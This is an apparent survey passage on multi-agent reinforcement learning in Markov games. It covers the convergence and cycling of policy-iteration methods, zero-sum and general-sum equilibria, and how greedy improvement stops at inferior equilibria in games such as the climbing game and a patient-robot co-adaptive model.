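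The thresholds also suggest that the program did not follow the theory exactly. At η = 0.0001, the patient stops with a value of 0.187, although switching to 0000 would give 0.210. This loss of 0.023 exceeds the bound of 50η = 0.005. The program must have measured gains differently from the theorem, perhaps because of how it handled the hidden states.

Guo and colleagues also tried a rule that adds up the possible gains over several rounds and lets an agent switch only when the total is large enough. With this rule, the agents settled on the best pair.

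### Small steps instead of full switches

Policy iteration requires a model of the game. Agents that learn from experience usually change their policies gradually, which can prevent cycling even when both agents update at the same time.

The main results concern Markov potential games. These games have a single function Φ of the agents' policies such that whenever one agent changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Every common-reward game is a Markov potential game, with the common value as Φ.

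A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if each state is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states in which one agent receives 2 per step in the first state and the other receives 2 per step in the second. Rewards do not depend on actions, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the state changes whenever the agents' actions differ, so one agent wants the actions to match and the other wants them to differ, as in matching pennies. The game has no deterministic equilibrium, so it cannot be a Markov potential game. This problem does not arise if every state is a potential game and the actions do not affect the transitions.

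Leonardos and colleagues study policy gradient, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its action probabilities a little in the direction that most increases its own value. In a Markov potential game, each agent's gradient is the part of the gradient of Φ that corresponds to its own policy. When all agents step simultaneously, they therefore take a single gradient step on Φ, and Φ increases every time if the steps are small enough.

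They prove that the agents come within ε of an equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If the agents have to estimate their gradients from samples of play, the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε⁶. The theorem guarantees only that the agents reach some equilibrium.

Halving the rewards in the matching game brings them into the theorem's range, and with γ = 0.9 the prescribed step size is then about 0.00014. From the mismatched start where full best responses cycle forever, both agents play 1 after about 1,500 steps. The theorem's general bound is much weaker, allowing about 5.8 billion steps for ε = 0.1 with a best possible value of 10.

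The proof has two parts, and only the first carries over to games with private states. Small steps still increase the common value, so the agents approach a point where no small change helps. To show that such a point is an equilibrium, Leonardos and colleagues use a result about single agents that see the whole state. An agent that cannot see part of the state may stop at a point where a large change would help even though no small change does.

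*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) proves convergence for agents that know even less. Each agent observes the state, its own action and its own reward, but not the other agents' actions, and has no model of the game. It updates an actor and two critics at different speeds.

- A fast critic estimates how good each of the agent's own actions is.
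- An actor, which is the agent's randomised policy, moves part of the way towards the action that the fast critic rates highest. It always leaves some probability for exploring other actions.
- A slow critic estimates the value of each state.

The different speeds make the game look almost stationary to each agent, because the fast critic can track the partner's changing policy and the state values barely change while the actors adjust.

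The matching game shows why partial moves help. Suppose Agent 0 starts with action 0 and Agent 1 with action 1, and each gradually moves towards its best response. Agent 0's probability of playing 1 rises while Agent 1's falls at the same rate. When Agent 0's reaches 1/3, Agent 1's is still 2/3. An agent's best response is to play 1 when the other agent's probability of playing 1 is above 1/3, so from then on both agents move towards action 1.

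With a common reward, Donmez and colleagues could not use the contraction argument that works for zero-sum games, because different equilibria can have different values. They show instead that the value estimates are almost monotonic. The estimates can fall, but the total size of later falls shrinks to zero, so they converge. The agents then approach a pair of policies from which no agent can gain more than

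2ε · R/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is now the exploration rate and R is the largest expected reward in absolute terms. In the matching game, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.002, this is 0.8, compared with a best value of 20.

They tested the method on randomly generated common-reward games with three agents, three states and three actions per agent. At γ = 0.8, the average possible gain fell below the bound of 0.1 within 10 million steps.

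The theorem assumes that every state can follow every other in one step, whatever the agents do. The game that Su and colleagues print in full meets this assumption, but for the theorem to apply, the patient and the robot would also have to see each other's private states.

Donmez and colleagues also discuss an earlier method by Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel (2017), a decentralised form of Q-learning for finding deterministic equilibria. It converges in weakly acyclic games, where the agents can reach an equilibrium from any pair of policies through some sequence of best responses, one agent at a time. The proof for alternating improvement shows that every common-reward game with a visible state is weakly acyclic.

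## When the agents' rewards differ

Some of the earlier results hold even when the agents' rewards differ. A fixed pair of policies still has exactly one value for each agent, an agent with a fixed partner still has a best response, and an equilibrium still exists if both agents see the whole state. Other results need the common reward because their proofs assume that whatever helps one agent helps the other. The following table compares games in which both agents see the whole state.

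| | Common reward | Zero-sum | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic equilibrium | Always | Not always | Not always |
| All equilibria have the same value | Not always | Always | Not always |
| Contraction whose fixed point is an equilibrium value | Joint optimality map | Shapley's operator | None in general |
| Best responses in turn reach an equilibrium | Always, if ties keep the current policy | Not always | Not always |

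### Shapley's operator

In a zero-sum game, Agent 1's value is always the negative of Agent 0's, so one number V(s) per state is enough. Given a guess V about these numbers, the agents face a one-shot game in each state s, where Agent 0 receives

r(s, a₀, a₁) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a₀, a₁) · V(s′)

and Agent 1 loses the same amount. The value of a one-shot zero-sum game is the most that Agent 0 can guarantee on average by randomising. By the minimax theorem, it is also the least to which Agent 1 can hold Agent 0. Shapley's operator replaces V(s) with this value in every state.

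The operator is a contraction with factor γ, by nearly the same argument as for the optimality maps. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the payoffs in the two one-shot games differ by at most γd. A randomised choice that guarantees Agent 0 an amount w in one game therefore guarantees at least w − γd in the other, so the values of the two games also differ by at most γd.

The operator thus has exactly one fixed point, the value of the Markov game. Policies that solve the one-shot games at the fixed point form an equilibrium from every state.

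Garrido-Merchán works through a game with two states that alternate regardless of the agents' actions. The first state is matching pennies, which has value 0. In the second, Agent 0's rewards are 0 and 3 for its first action and 2 and −1 for its second, depending on Agent 1's action. Agent 0 can guarantee an expected reward of 1 there by choosing each action with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the fixed point satisfies V(first) = 0.9 × V(second) and V(second) = 1 + 0.9 × V(first), so the values are about 4.74 and 5.26.

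The value is unique, but the policies may not be. If the rewards were 0 everywhere, for instance, every pair of policies would be an equilibrium. As Song, Lee and Yang (2023), in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?*, explain, each agent has a convex set of equilibrium policies in each state, and any policy from one agent's set forms an equilibrium with any policy from the other's. To see why, let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be equilibria, with Agent 0's policy first. Neither agent gains by deviating from either pair, so

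V(x, y) ≥ V(x′, y) ≥ V(x′, y′) ≥ V(x, y′) ≥ V(x, y).

All four values are therefore equal, and the mixed pairs are also equilibria. Agents in a zero-sum game do not need to agree on an equilibrium, whereas agents in the matching game get nothing if they choose policies from different equilibria.

### How naive policy iteration cycles

Value iteration with Shapley's operator converges slowly when γ is close to 1, as single-agent value iteration does. In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a form of policy iteration that is often called naive policy iteration.

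1. Begin with any guess V.
2. Improvement: solve the one-shot game in each state to get a policy for each agent.
3. Evaluation: solve the linear Bellman equations for the value of this pair, which becomes the new V.
4. Repeat until V stops changing.

Van der Wal showed in 1978 that this procedure can cycle forever. This can happen even in a game with one state. The table gives Agent 0's rewards in such a game, where γ is 0.9.

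| | Agent 1 stops | Agent 1 goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0 pays** | −1, play continues | −1, play continues |
| **Agent 0 waits** | 0, game ends | 1, play continues |

The value is 0, because Agent 0 should wait and Agent 1 should stop. Suppose the first guess is V = 10. Paying then appears to be worth −1 + 9 = 8, while waiting is worth 0 because Agent 1 would stop. Agent 0 therefore pays, and evaluating this policy gives V = −10, the value of paying forever. With V = −10, Agent 1 prefers going on to stopping, because going on makes waiting worth 1 − 9 = −8 to Agent 0 instead of 0. Agent 0 still prefers waiting, since paying is worth −10. Evaluating "wait" and "go on" gives V = 10, and the cycle repeats. Any first guess above 1.12 or below −1.12 leads to this cycle.

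Under a common reward, alternating improvement works because neither agent's change lowers the score of the current pair. Here Agent 1's improvement lowers Agent 0's score, so a round can start at 10 and produce a one-shot value of 8. Nothing then prevents the values from returning to where they were. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) identifies this loss of monotonicity as the main obstacle to a convergence proof.

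### Hoffman and Karp's remedy

Hoffman and Karp had already published, in 1966, a version that converges. It evaluates Agent 0's new policy against Agent 1's best response instead of the policy Agent 1 chose in the one-shot games. V is then the amount Agent 0's policy guarantees. In the next round, Agent 0 could keep its old policy and still guarantee V, so the one-shot values are at least V and the guarantee never falls.

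In the one-state game, Agent 0 first pays, which guarantees −10. It then waits, Agent 1's best response is to stop, and the procedure ends at the correct value of 0.

The disadvantage is that evaluation takes more computation. Finding Agent 1's best response means solving a Markov decision process, whereas naive policy iteration only solves linear equations. Winnicki and Srikant cite a result that the number of Markov decision processes to solve can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

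### A safeguard that can get stuck

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski tried to keep the fast evaluation. Naive policy iteration is Newton's method for finding a V that Shapley's operator leaves unchanged. The residual in a state is the change that applying the operator once would make to V there. Newton's method can overshoot, so their algorithm shortens each step until the sum of the squared residuals falls by enough. In the one-state game, a full step between 10 and −10 leaves the size of the residual at 2, so the algorithm rejects it. Half a step lands on the correct value of 0.

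Pérolat and colleagues found a gap in the convergence proof in 2016 but still expected the algorithm to work. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) shows that it can fail. The paper's counterexample has three states and γ = 0.6, and only Agent 1 has a choice of actions. In the first state, both of Agent 1's actions give Agent 0 a reward of about −0.71. One action leads to a state where Agent 0 loses 0.5 at every step forever, and the other leads to a state where Agent 0 gains 0.5 at every step.

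If the first guess is 0 everywhere, the two actions tie. Suppose the algorithm picks the one that leads to Agent 0's gains. After a fraction t of the Newton step, the sum of the squared residuals is about 1 + 0.12t + 1.13t². This is above its starting value of 1 for every positive t, so the algorithm keeps shortening the step forever and never moves.

The safeguard causes this failure. Only one agent makes choices, so naive policy iteration is ordinary policy iteration, which converges. The full step raises the sum from 1 to 2.25, but it also gives the two later states their correct values of −1.25 and 1.25, and Agent 1 then switches to the right action.

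### Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration

Badger and colleagues propose Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), which checks the result of each step.

1. Compute the new pair of policies and its value, as in naive policy iteration.
2. If the largest residual has fallen to at most γ times its old size, accept the new value.
3. If not, either repair the new value by applying Shapley's operator to it a limited number of times, or discard it and apply the operator once to the old value.

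Every round then reduces the largest residual by at least the factor γ, as value iteration does, so the algorithm cannot cycle. In the one-state game without repairs, RCPI rejects the jump from 10 to −10 and moves to 8. It continues through 6.2, 4.58, 3.12 and 1.81 to 0.63, where both agents' policies are correct, and then reaches 0. Value iteration takes the same path, so the policy steps don't speed up convergence in this game.

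They save a lot of time in larger problems. The table gives median runtimes in seconds from Badger and colleagues' tests. The large games had 200 to 1,000 states, with γ between 0.9 and 0.999. In the inventory problems, a single decision maker plans against the worst transition probabilities in a given set, which is mathematically similar to playing against an opponent.

| Method | Small games | Large games | Large inventory problems |
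|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253 | 23,630 |
| Hoffman and Karp | 0.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Winnicki and Srikant | 1.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Naive policy iteration | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87.2 |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | 86.9 |
| RCPI with unlimited repairs | 0.3 | 2.3 | 84.8 |

RCPI was about 110 times as fast as value iteration on the large games. Naive policy iteration had an equally fast median, but the median does not reflect the inventory problems on which it got stuck in cycles. The counterexamples therefore matter in practice, even though most runs converge.

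### Looking further ahead

Winnicki and Srikant's own method applies Shapley's operator H − 1 times before the agents choose their policies, and then evaluates the chosen pair for m steps. They prove that it converges if

γ^(H−1) × (1 + 2(1 + γ^m)/(1 − γ)) < 1.

With exact evaluation, this requires 29 applications of the operator per round at γ = 0.9 and 528 at γ = 0.99. Each application solves a one-shot game in every state.

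The guaranteed rate of convergence is also slow. With 29 applications at γ = 0.9, the theorem ensures that each round reduces the error to at most 0.94 of its previous size, whereas the 29 applications alone would reduce it to at most 0.05. The theorem therefore shows that enough lookahead outweighs any harm from the evaluation step, but not that evaluation makes the method faster. Badger and colleagues' runtimes suggest that it does, since the method took less than a third as long as value iteration on the small games.

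All these methods need a model of the game and one program that computes both policies. Song and colleagues designed a method in which each agent updates its own policy without knowing the other's, and both use the same rule. The method switches between a slow procedure that converges from any start and a fast one that converges only if it starts near an equilibrium. The policies' distance to the set of equilibria then shrinks geometrically, at a rate that depends on the game.

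### Why the value of a Nash equilibrium gives no contraction

*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) points out that Shapley's method does not extend to other rewards, because a general one-shot game has no unique value. An extension would solve a one-shot game in each state and use each agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium as its new value, but that payoff can depend on which equilibrium is chosen. In the matching game, for example, it could be 2, 1 or 2/3.

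A rule for choosing among equilibria does not restore the contraction. Suppose only Agent 0 has a choice. Its first action gives 1.01 to Agent 0 and 10 to Agent 1, and its second gives 1 to Agent 0 and nothing to Agent 1. The only equilibrium is the first action. If the 1.01 falls to 0.99, the only equilibrium is the second action, and Agent 1's payoff falls from 10 to 0. No ordinary discount factor can offset a change of 10 in a value caused by a change of 0.02 in a payoff. This cannot happen with a common reward or in a zero-sum game, because whenever Agent 0 is nearly indifferent between two actions in those games, so is Agent 1.

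Without a contraction, the iteration can have several fixed points. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) describes a game with γ = 2/3 that continues only if both agents cooperate. Suppose its rewards are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Let V be the value of continuing, and suppose the agents always choose the best equilibrium of the one-shot game.

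- If V is below 3, cooperating pays less than 3 + 2/3 × 3 = 5, so a lone defector gains. Both agents defect, and the new V is 1.
- If V is above 3, cooperation is an equilibrium and V moves towards 9, the value of cooperating forever.

Value iteration usually starts with all values at 0, so it would never find the cooperative equilibrium. After n sweeps, it has solved a game that ends after n steps. In that game, both agents defect at the last step, so they also defect at the step before, and so on back to the first.

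Gan and Majumdar's algorithm keeps a set of possible values for each state. It begins with sets that are too large and removes values that no equilibrium could produce. Because the sets only shrink, the algorithm converges without relying on a contraction. In the resulting equilibria, unlike those considered so far, the agents' actions may depend on the whole history of play, and a coordinator sends each agent private recommendations.

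### What Nash-Q has to assume

Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman published in 2003, applies the same idea to agents that learn from experience. Each agent estimates both agents' Q-values. A Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking a given pair of actions in a given state and following the current policies afterwards. After each step, each agent updates these estimates using the payoffs from a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game at the next state.

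According to Garrido-Merchán, the convergence proof assumes that one of two conditions holds throughout learning:

- Every one-shot game that arises has a pair of actions that gives both agents their highest payoff, and the agents always choose such a pair.
- Every one-shot game has a saddle point, as zero-sum games do, and the agents always choose a saddle point.

A designer cannot check this in advance, because the one-shot games depend on estimates that change during learning. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the result effectively covers only cooperative and zero-sum games. In the matching game, the first condition requires both agents to choose action 1 every time, so under that condition the agents never face the problem of selecting an equilibrium.

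*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) uses correlated equilibria instead. In such an equilibrium, a referee draws a pair of actions at random and tells each agent its own action, and neither agent can gain by disobeying. Linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium efficiently, but the convergence proofs for the paper's variants of Q-learning again cover only common-reward and zero-sum games.

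### Cyclic equilibria

These methods can fail even in a game with two states where only one agent acts at a time. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gives the following example with γ = 0.75.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Agent 0's reward | Agent 1's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent 0 | keep | 1 | 0 | A |
| A | Agent 0 | send | 0 | 3 | B |
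| B | Agent 1 | keep | 3 | 1 | B |
| B | Agent 1 | send | 0 | 0 | A |

No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. If Agent 1 keeps, Agent 0 prefers to send. If Agent 0 sends, Agent 1 prefers to send too. Agent 0 then prefers to keep, so Agent 1 does too, and the cycle repeats. In the one equilibrium where policies depend only on the state, Agent 0 sends with probability 2/3 and Agent 1 with probability 5/12. The randomization is surprising because each agent sees the state and acts alone, so neither has anything to hide.

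In this equilibrium, both of Agent 0's actions in state A have a Q-value of 4, and so do both of Agent 1's actions in state B. Each agent is therefore indifferent between its actions, but Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the Q-values do not determine how often it must send to keep the other agent indifferent. For instance, if we raise Agent 0's reward for sending from 0 to 0.25, and its reward when Agent 1 keeps from 3 to 3.25, all the equilibrium Q-values stay the same, but Agent 1 must now send with probability 1/2. No method that derives policies from Q-values alone can therefore be right in both games. Zinkevich and colleagues note that also storing the state values might help. Here, Agent 0's value in state B differs between the games, at 5.33 in the original and 5 in the altered one.

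If value iteration starts from 0 in the original game, it settles into a cycle of five pairs of policies. The agents can follow these pairs as a plan by using them in the reverse of the order in which value iteration finds them.

| Step of the plan | Agent 0 in state A | Agent 1 in state B | Agent 0's value in A | Agent 1's value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 2 | keep | keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |
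| 3 | keep | send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
| 4 | send | send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 5 | send | keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |

After step 5 the agents return to step 1. At every step, each agent's action is best given the rest of the plan, so neither gains by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. The agents need a shared clock to follow it, because the state alone does not determine their actions. Each agent's value in the states where it chooses is higher than in the randomised equilibrium, where it is 4.

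Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games. It reached a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of games where the agents took turns, counting a single repeated policy as a cycle. About half of the games in which it found no stationary equilibrium had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. When the agents acted simultaneously, one version reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per agent, none of the methods they tried found a stationary equilibrium.

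### What irreducibility can restore

Irreducibility alone does not prevent such cycles. If each move in the game above had a tiny chance of leading to the other state instead, the chain would be irreducible under every pair of policies. But in each round of the cycle, the chosen action beats the alternative by at least 0.06, so if that chance were small enough, the agents would make the same choices and the cycle would persist.

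Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, assume irreducibility and a further condition. In their games, each agent maximises its long-run average reward under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Opposed rewards are not enough to make such a game zero-sum, because the transition probabilities that are worst for one agent may not be worst for the other.

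An equilibrium exists if every pair of deterministic policies produces an irreducible chain under all the allowed probabilities. Without such a condition, there may be no equilibrium, and Roch and Wang give a counterexample with three states and two actions per agent. To find an equilibrium, they use a form of value iteration that, like Nash-Q, solves a one-shot game in each state. They prove that it converges by showing that each sweep shrinks the span of the errors. The proof requires an additional assumption about the one-shot games and their equilibria, since an arbitrary choice of equilibrium can still prevent convergence. Roch and Wang mention cooperative games and Markov potential games as cases that meet such assumptions, so their result is restricted in much the same way as Nash-Q.

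Their second algorithm doesn't require one-shot equilibria. It gradually reduces a measure that is 0 at equilibria and positive everywhere else, but it may stop while the measure is still positive.

### People facing adaptive machines

When rewards differ, how an agent adapts can determine which outcome the pair reaches. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports a test of this with 60 people recruited online, 20 for each of three experiments. Each person moved a cursor to choose a number h between −1 and 1, while a machine chose a number m. The person had to minimize a cost that depended on both numbers, and saw that cost as a bar on the screen but could not see m. The machine had its own cost, m²/2 + h² − hm.

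Chasnov and colleagues chose the two cost functions so that different kinds of equilibrium would lie at different points.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

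In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one agent leads by choosing its action with the other's best response in mind. With consistent conjectures, each agent correctly anticipates how the other will respond to its action.

In the first experiment, the machine changed m by gradient descent on its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest, m stayed at −0.2. At the fastest, the machine copied the person's number almost instantly, so m = h. People's typical actions matched the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. The slow result is weaker evidence than the fast one, because the machine was already at its Nash action and the person only had to find a best response to it. If people had also followed the gradient of their own cost while treating m as fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where the actions settled. They must have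 responded to how the machine reacted to them.

In the second experiment, the machine set m as a linear function of h. It changed this rule slightly between paired trials to estimate how the person responded, then adopted the best rule given that estimate. Over ten rounds, the pair moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards consistent conjectures, which left the person better off and the machine worse off. The shift was statistically significant for the slope of the machine's rule but not for the actions.

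In the third experiment, the machine varied the slope of its rule and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that lowered its own cost. In theory, this leads to the rule m = (5/11)h, under which the person's cost is lowest at h = 0, the machine's optimum. After ten rounds, the machine's cost was not significantly different from its minimum of 0, although the slope had not fully reached 5/11. The machine steered people to its optimum without estimating their cost function, while they kept choosing what was best for them under its rule.

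## How greedy improvement stops at an inferior equilibrium

Agents that share a reward, see the whole state and improve their policies in turn always stop at a Nash equilibrium, as the proof for alternating improvement showed. The equilibrium they reach depends on their initial policies and which agent updates first. The procedure is a form of coordinate ascent, so it stops as soon as no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone, even if the agents could improve it by changing their policies together.

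### One change at a time

Suppose Agent 0 starts the matching game playing 1 and Agent 1 starts playing 0, which earns nothing. If Agent 0 moves first, it switches to 0 to match its partner, and they stop at a value of 10. If Agent 1 moves first, it switches to 1, and they stop at 20. Bertsekas uses the same game to make this point, with costs equal to 2 minus the rewards here.

The agent that moves first copies the other's action, so its own starting action does not affect the result. Whichever agent moves first, two of the four starting pairs of actions end at 10.

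Once both agents play 0, staying scores 10 and switching alone scores less. A planner would also consider switching both actions, which scores 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, but neither agent makes that comparison.

Small joint changes don't help either. If both agents raise their probability of playing 1 from 0 to t, the value is 10 × (3t² − 2t + 1). It falls to 6.7 at t = 1/3 and does not return to 10 until t = 2/3.

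The best-response calculation for Agent 0 also assumes that Agent 1 never moves, so a permanent switch to 1 has a value of 0. If Agent 1 followed n steps later, the switch would be worth 20 × 0.9ⁿ, which is more than 10 for delays of up to six steps.

Bertsekas points out that any optimisation problem in which coordinate descent gets stuck can be turned into an example of this kind. He considers such a stopping point acceptable for many problems, and doubts that a simple starting policy would often already be one. But repeated improvement can still lead to one, and he warns in his later paper on value iteration that such a point "may offer no guarantees of quality".

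### How much the agents can lose

If the reward for both playing 0 is a small positive number ε instead of 1, both playing 0 is still an equilibrium, but its value is only 10ε. With ε = 0.01, the agents can stop at a value of 0.1 when 20 is available. Alternating improvement therefore guarantees no fixed share of the best value. The only general limit on the loss is the range of the per-step reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 20 here.

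Making the inferior equilibrium worse does not make the agents less likely to end there. A best response depends only on which entry in a row or column is largest, not on how much larger it is, so half of the starting pairs still lead to the inferior equilibrium.

Adding states can make the problem worse. Suppose the agents play the matching game in each of ten states, and their actions don't affect which state comes next. They can settle on either matched pair in each state, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic equilibria. The agents reach the best one only if the second mover starts with the one policy, out of its 1,024, that plays 1 in all ten states.

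### When a mismatch is costly

So far the agents have computed exact best responses. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied agents that learn the rewards by trial and error. Their penalty game has the following common reward, where k is zero or negative.

| | Agent 1 plays 0 | Agent 1 plays 1 | Agent 1 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
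| **Agent 0 plays 0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 0 plays 1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 plays 2** | k | 0 | 10 |

There are three deterministic equilibria, two worth 10 per step and one worth 2. For every k, a third of the starting pairs lead to the equilibrium worth 2 when best responses are exact.

The value of k strongly affects which equilibrium learning agents reach. Early on, each agent tries its actions almost at random. Against such a partner, an agent earns an average of (10 + k)/3 from action 0 or 2 and 2/3 from action 1, so action 1 looks best if k is below −8. At k = −100, where these averages are −30 and 0.67, Claus and Boutilier found that the agents almost always settled on the equilibrium worth 2. They reached an equilibrium worth 10 more often as k got closer to 0.

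Their climbing game has a single best equilibrium, worth 11, and an inferior one worth 7.

| | Agent 1 plays 0 | Agent 1 plays 1 | Agent 1 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0 plays 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 plays 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 plays 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, only action 2 has a positive average payoff for either agent, so both start with it and earn 5. Agent 1 then finds that switching to action 1 earns 6. Agent 0 switches to action 1 as well, and they stay there, earning 7. For action 0 to be Agent 0's best choice, Agent 1 would have to play action 0 at least 65% of the time, assuming it splits the rest equally between its other actions.

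Changing the penalty from −30 to 0 would not change either agent's exact best responses, and a third of the starting pairs would still lead to 11. The penalty hurts learners because they average over a partner's experiments.

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) defines this problem formally. A pair of policies "shadows" an equilibrium if the worst value after one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst value after one agent deviates from the pair. In the climbing game, the pair worth 5 shadows both equilibria, because the worst deviation from it gives 0 and the worst deviation from either equilibrium gives −30. The definition does not measure how serious the problem is. In the penalty game, the safe equilibrium shadows the two best ones for any negative k, but at k = −1 the best equilibria's actions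 still average 3 against a random partner, compared with 0.67 for the safe action.

Claus and Boutilier argue that learners of this kind converge to an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time, but that equilibrium may not be the best one. To escape an inferior equilibrium, both agents usually have to experiment at the same time. If each independently explores in 1% of steps, both explore in only one step in 10,000, and they must also happen to try matching actions.

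Knowing the whole reward table does not solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learn the value of every pair of actions, and these performed only slightly better. Such agents can identify a better pair, but each still rates its own actions by their average value over what it expects its partner to do.

More recent methods have the same difficulty. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares learners that estimate values from their own actions alone with learners that use both agents' actions. In 50 runs of the climbing game per method, both kinds converged to the pair in which each agent plays its third action. That pair earns 5 in the table above and is not even an equilibrium. The climbing game is still a standard test, and *QSIM* (2026) notes that many algorithms converge to its safer outcomes.

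### The game that Su and colleagues print

Su and colleagues give a full example of an inferior equilibrium in the co-adaptive model. The patient starts with policy 0000 and the robot with 1000. Standard policy iteration ends with the patient at 1100 and the robot at 1010, for a value of 9.81. The best pair has a value of 9.99, so the loss is 1.8%.

Two details do not fit the printed matrices. With γ = 0.9, as in the algorithm listing, no pair of policies could be worth more than 9.06, because the largest rewards multiply to 0.906. A discount factor of about 0.98 fits both reported values. The robot's final policy, printed as 1010, is probably a misprint for 1000. When the patient plays 1100, the robot averages 0.1933 per step with 1010 and 0.1952 with 1000, so it would not stop at 1010.

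With that correction, the matrices give the following average rewards per step.

| | Robot plays 1000 | Robot plays 0000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient plays 1100** | 0.1952 | 0.1902 |
| **Patient plays 0100** | 0.1951 | 0.1987 |

This is another version of the matching game. The two equilibria differ in only one action per agent, the one each chooses when its private state and the shared state are both 0. At the inferior equilibrium both agents choose 1 there, and at the best equilibrium both choose 0. (The averages of 0.1952 and 0.1987 also match those of pairs B and A in the earlier comparison of discount factors, so that comparison probably used the same game.)

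The outcome also depends on which agent moves first. From the reported start, if the patient moves first, it switches to 1100, the robot keeps 1000, and they stop at the inferior equilibrium. If the robot moves first, it switches to 0000, and the patient then switches to 0100, which gives the best pair.

If the patient switched to 0100 at the inferior equilibrium, the average reward would fall by less than 0.1%, and the robot would then have a reason to switch as well. But greedy improvement excludes any switch that lowers the reward, so it stops at this equilibrium.

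Policy 1100 uses only the patient's private state. Su and colleagues found that 9.81 is also the best value the agents can reach if the patient ignores the shared state. If the patient ignores its private state instead, the best value is 9.05. Stopping at this equilibrium therefore loses the agents as much as they would lose if the patient could not see the shared state.

Su and colleagues list this game as meeting the information condition, but the matrices show that it fails the condition at the inferior equilibrium. When the patient's private state and the shared state are both 0, action 1 scores higher if the robot's private state is 0, and action 0 scores higher if it is 1. Their test may therefore have been less strict than the condition in their theorem.

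### One thousand random games

Su and colleagues checked each of their 1,000 randomly generated games for three properties.

| Property | Number of games |
|---|---|
| One agent has a dominant policy | 150 |
| The information condition holds | 516 |
| The agents reach the best equilibrium from every start tested | 652 |

Every game that met the information condition and had a dominant policy also succeeded, as the theorem on dominant policies implies. But neither property is necessary for success. At least 136 games succeeded without the information condition, and at least 652 − 150 = 502 succeeded without a dominant policy.

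Su and colleagues do not report how many games both had a dominant policy and met the information condition, so the theorem explains at most 150 of the successes and possibly far fewer. The counts also don't show whether the information condition makes success more likely, because anywhere from 168 to all 516 of the games that met it could have succeeded.

The other 348 games failed from at least one start. Some of the failed runs may have stopped at an inferior equilibrium, while others may have cycled because an agent could not see part of the state. Su and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases.

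Su and colleagues do not say how many starts they used, so the 652 successes may include games with an inferior equilibrium that the tests missed. If only one of the second mover's 16 policies leads to an inferior equilibrium, for example, ten random starts would all miss it 52% of the time. A complete test would not take much longer. If each turn is a full best response, the result depends only on the second mover's starting policy, so 16 runs for each order of moves would cover all 256 starting pairs.

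### Comparison with random tables

These games have far more structure than 16 by 16 tables of independent random values, which have 256/31, or about 8.3, deterministic equilibria on average. Roberts, in *Pure Nash Equilibria of Coordination Matrix Games*, derives the full distribution. Its standard deviation is about 1.4 for a table of this size, and the probability of exactly one equilibrium is

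(16!)²/31!, or about 5 in 100 million.

Exact best responses fail when they start from an inferior equilibrium. So if Su and colleagues tested every starting point and used exact best responses, each of the 652 successful games had only one equilibrium.

In large random tables, greedy improvement rarely finds the best equilibrium. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) studies tables with K policies per agent as K grows. There are about K/2 equilibria, and each one near the top of the ranking attracts on average only about 2.7 of the second mover's K starting policies. The agents reach an equilibrium with an average rank of about 0.22K, only slightly better than the 0.25K they would get by picking one at random.

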